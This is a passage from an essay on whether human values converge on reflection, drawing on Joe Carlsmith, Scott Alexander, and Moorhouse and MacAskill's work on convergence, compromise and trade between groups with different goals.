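In *An even deeper atheism* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that this reasoning threatens agreement among humans as well. Suppose two agents, both of whom could be human, have slightly different values. They mostly agree about familiar options, but if one became extremely powerful, it could choose from a far wider range. The option it liked best might be so unusual that the other agent would see nothing good in it.

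Carlsmith quotes an example from Scott Alexander. Utilitarians, religious believers and people who live by strict rules agree that giving to charity is good and stealing from the poor is bad. But if each group pursued its theory to its limit, the utilitarians might fill the universe with rats on heroin, while the believers might spend all their time singing praise inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone. Carlsmith adds that some of his friends would be content with the endlessly repeated bliss that Yudkowsky considers worthless.

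Imperfect agreement does not have to end this badly. Suppose two people score a set of options, and their scores follow a joint bell curve with a correlation of 0.9. However many options there are, the first person's favourite will on average be 90% as far above the mean on the second person's scale as it is on the first's. Values are fragile only if agreement breaks down among the most extreme options. Carlsmith says people who use the argument need to explain when and why this happens. He also thinks many humans would do far better with the universe than an AI that only wanted paperclips.

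Humans do have an advantage here because, as Carlsmith notes in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, they are psychologically much more like one another than AI systems are like them. But nobody has shown how much similarity is enough. Carlsmith also argues that an AI system can be safe without sharing our ultimate goals exactly, as long as it reliably follows instructions and refuses to seize power. For instance, a system with a slightly unusual idea of honesty would rarely need to seize power to act on it.

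A commenter on *An even deeper atheism* thought its argument could imply too much. If adding powerful agents with different values always made things worse for us, population growth would be bad for everyone already alive. This is a good objection to treating every difference in values as a threat. It is weaker against Carlsmith's main example, in which one agent controls everything, because no one person born into the population gets that much power.

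### Would people agree if they thought for longer?

One reply to Carlsmith is that people would come to agree if they had enough time and information. They have similar bodies, brains and upbringings, and many of their moral disagreements rest on factual mistakes or errors in reasoning that advanced AI could help correct. Carlsmith calls this kind of convergence a convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended.

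Fin Moorhouse and Will MacAskill conclude in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) that present agreement is weak evidence for the hypothesis. People with very different values all want health and wealth, because these are useful for almost any purpose. Suppose two groups both want to spend the first 10 units of a society's resources on curing disease, but each wants to spend the rest on something the other considers worthless. If one group controls all the spending, the other approves of 83% of it when the society has 12 units, but only 1% when it has 1,000.

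People also have reasons to conform. The Mormon Church endorsed polygamy until the US government put it under intense pressure. In 1890 its president announced a revelation against the practice, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. Such agreement might not last if the pressure disappeared.

Moorhouse and MacAskill add that people have done very little moral reflection so far. They compare people today to walkers who set out from the same spot and are still close together after 10 metres, so we can infer little about where they will be after 100 miles. If two walkers' directions differ by 5 degrees, they are less than a metre apart after 10 metres but almost nine miles apart after 100 miles.

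The comparison assumes that nothing draws the walkers back together. Moral truth might do so, if it exists and people can discover it. Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that the truth might strike most people as so strange that they would refuse to act on it. Without such a truth, the similarity of human brains would have to draw values together, and they doubt that it could settle every detail. For example, two people who both wanted as much happiness as possible would still have to agree on which of countless possible experiences was the happiest.

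The seven cooperative rules are also weak evidence for convergence. If morality-as-cooperation is correct, they solve problems that people face whatever their ultimate goals are, so people with different goals can agree on the rules, just as they can agree on the value of health. Reflection also sometimes leads people away from the rules. Paul Bloom's utilitarian friends, for example, see no special duty to kin. The high ranking of benevolence in Schwartz's surveys is better evidence, because it concerns what people want for its own sake. But the respondents were rating a word, and two people who rate it highly could have very different ideas of what is good for others.

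### Living together without agreement

People may not need to converge on the same values. In *Being nicer than Clippy*, Carlsmith imagines a group of kind, law-abiding people whose only odd habit is spending their money on paperclips, which they store in their garages. Most of us would leave them alone, even if we thought they were wasting their money. He thinks being nice to others partly means giving some weight to what they want simply because they want it. Agents who do this, and who respect one another's boundaries, can live together even with different goals.

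People with different values can also trade. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a future in which most people want a fairly conventional utopia and a minority wants to create as much happiness as possible. The majority could take the Milky Way and leave the minority every other galaxy within reach, and both would get nearly everything they wanted.

The universal rules might be more useful for helping people with different goals deal with one another than as a guide to what is good. Respect for property and returning favours make such dealings easier, though revenge and favouring one's own group make them harder. But trade offers little to anyone who has nothing to bargain with. The seven rules don't require anyone to spare chickens, for example. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that people kill about 200 million chickens a day, and that chickens cannot protest or go on strike.
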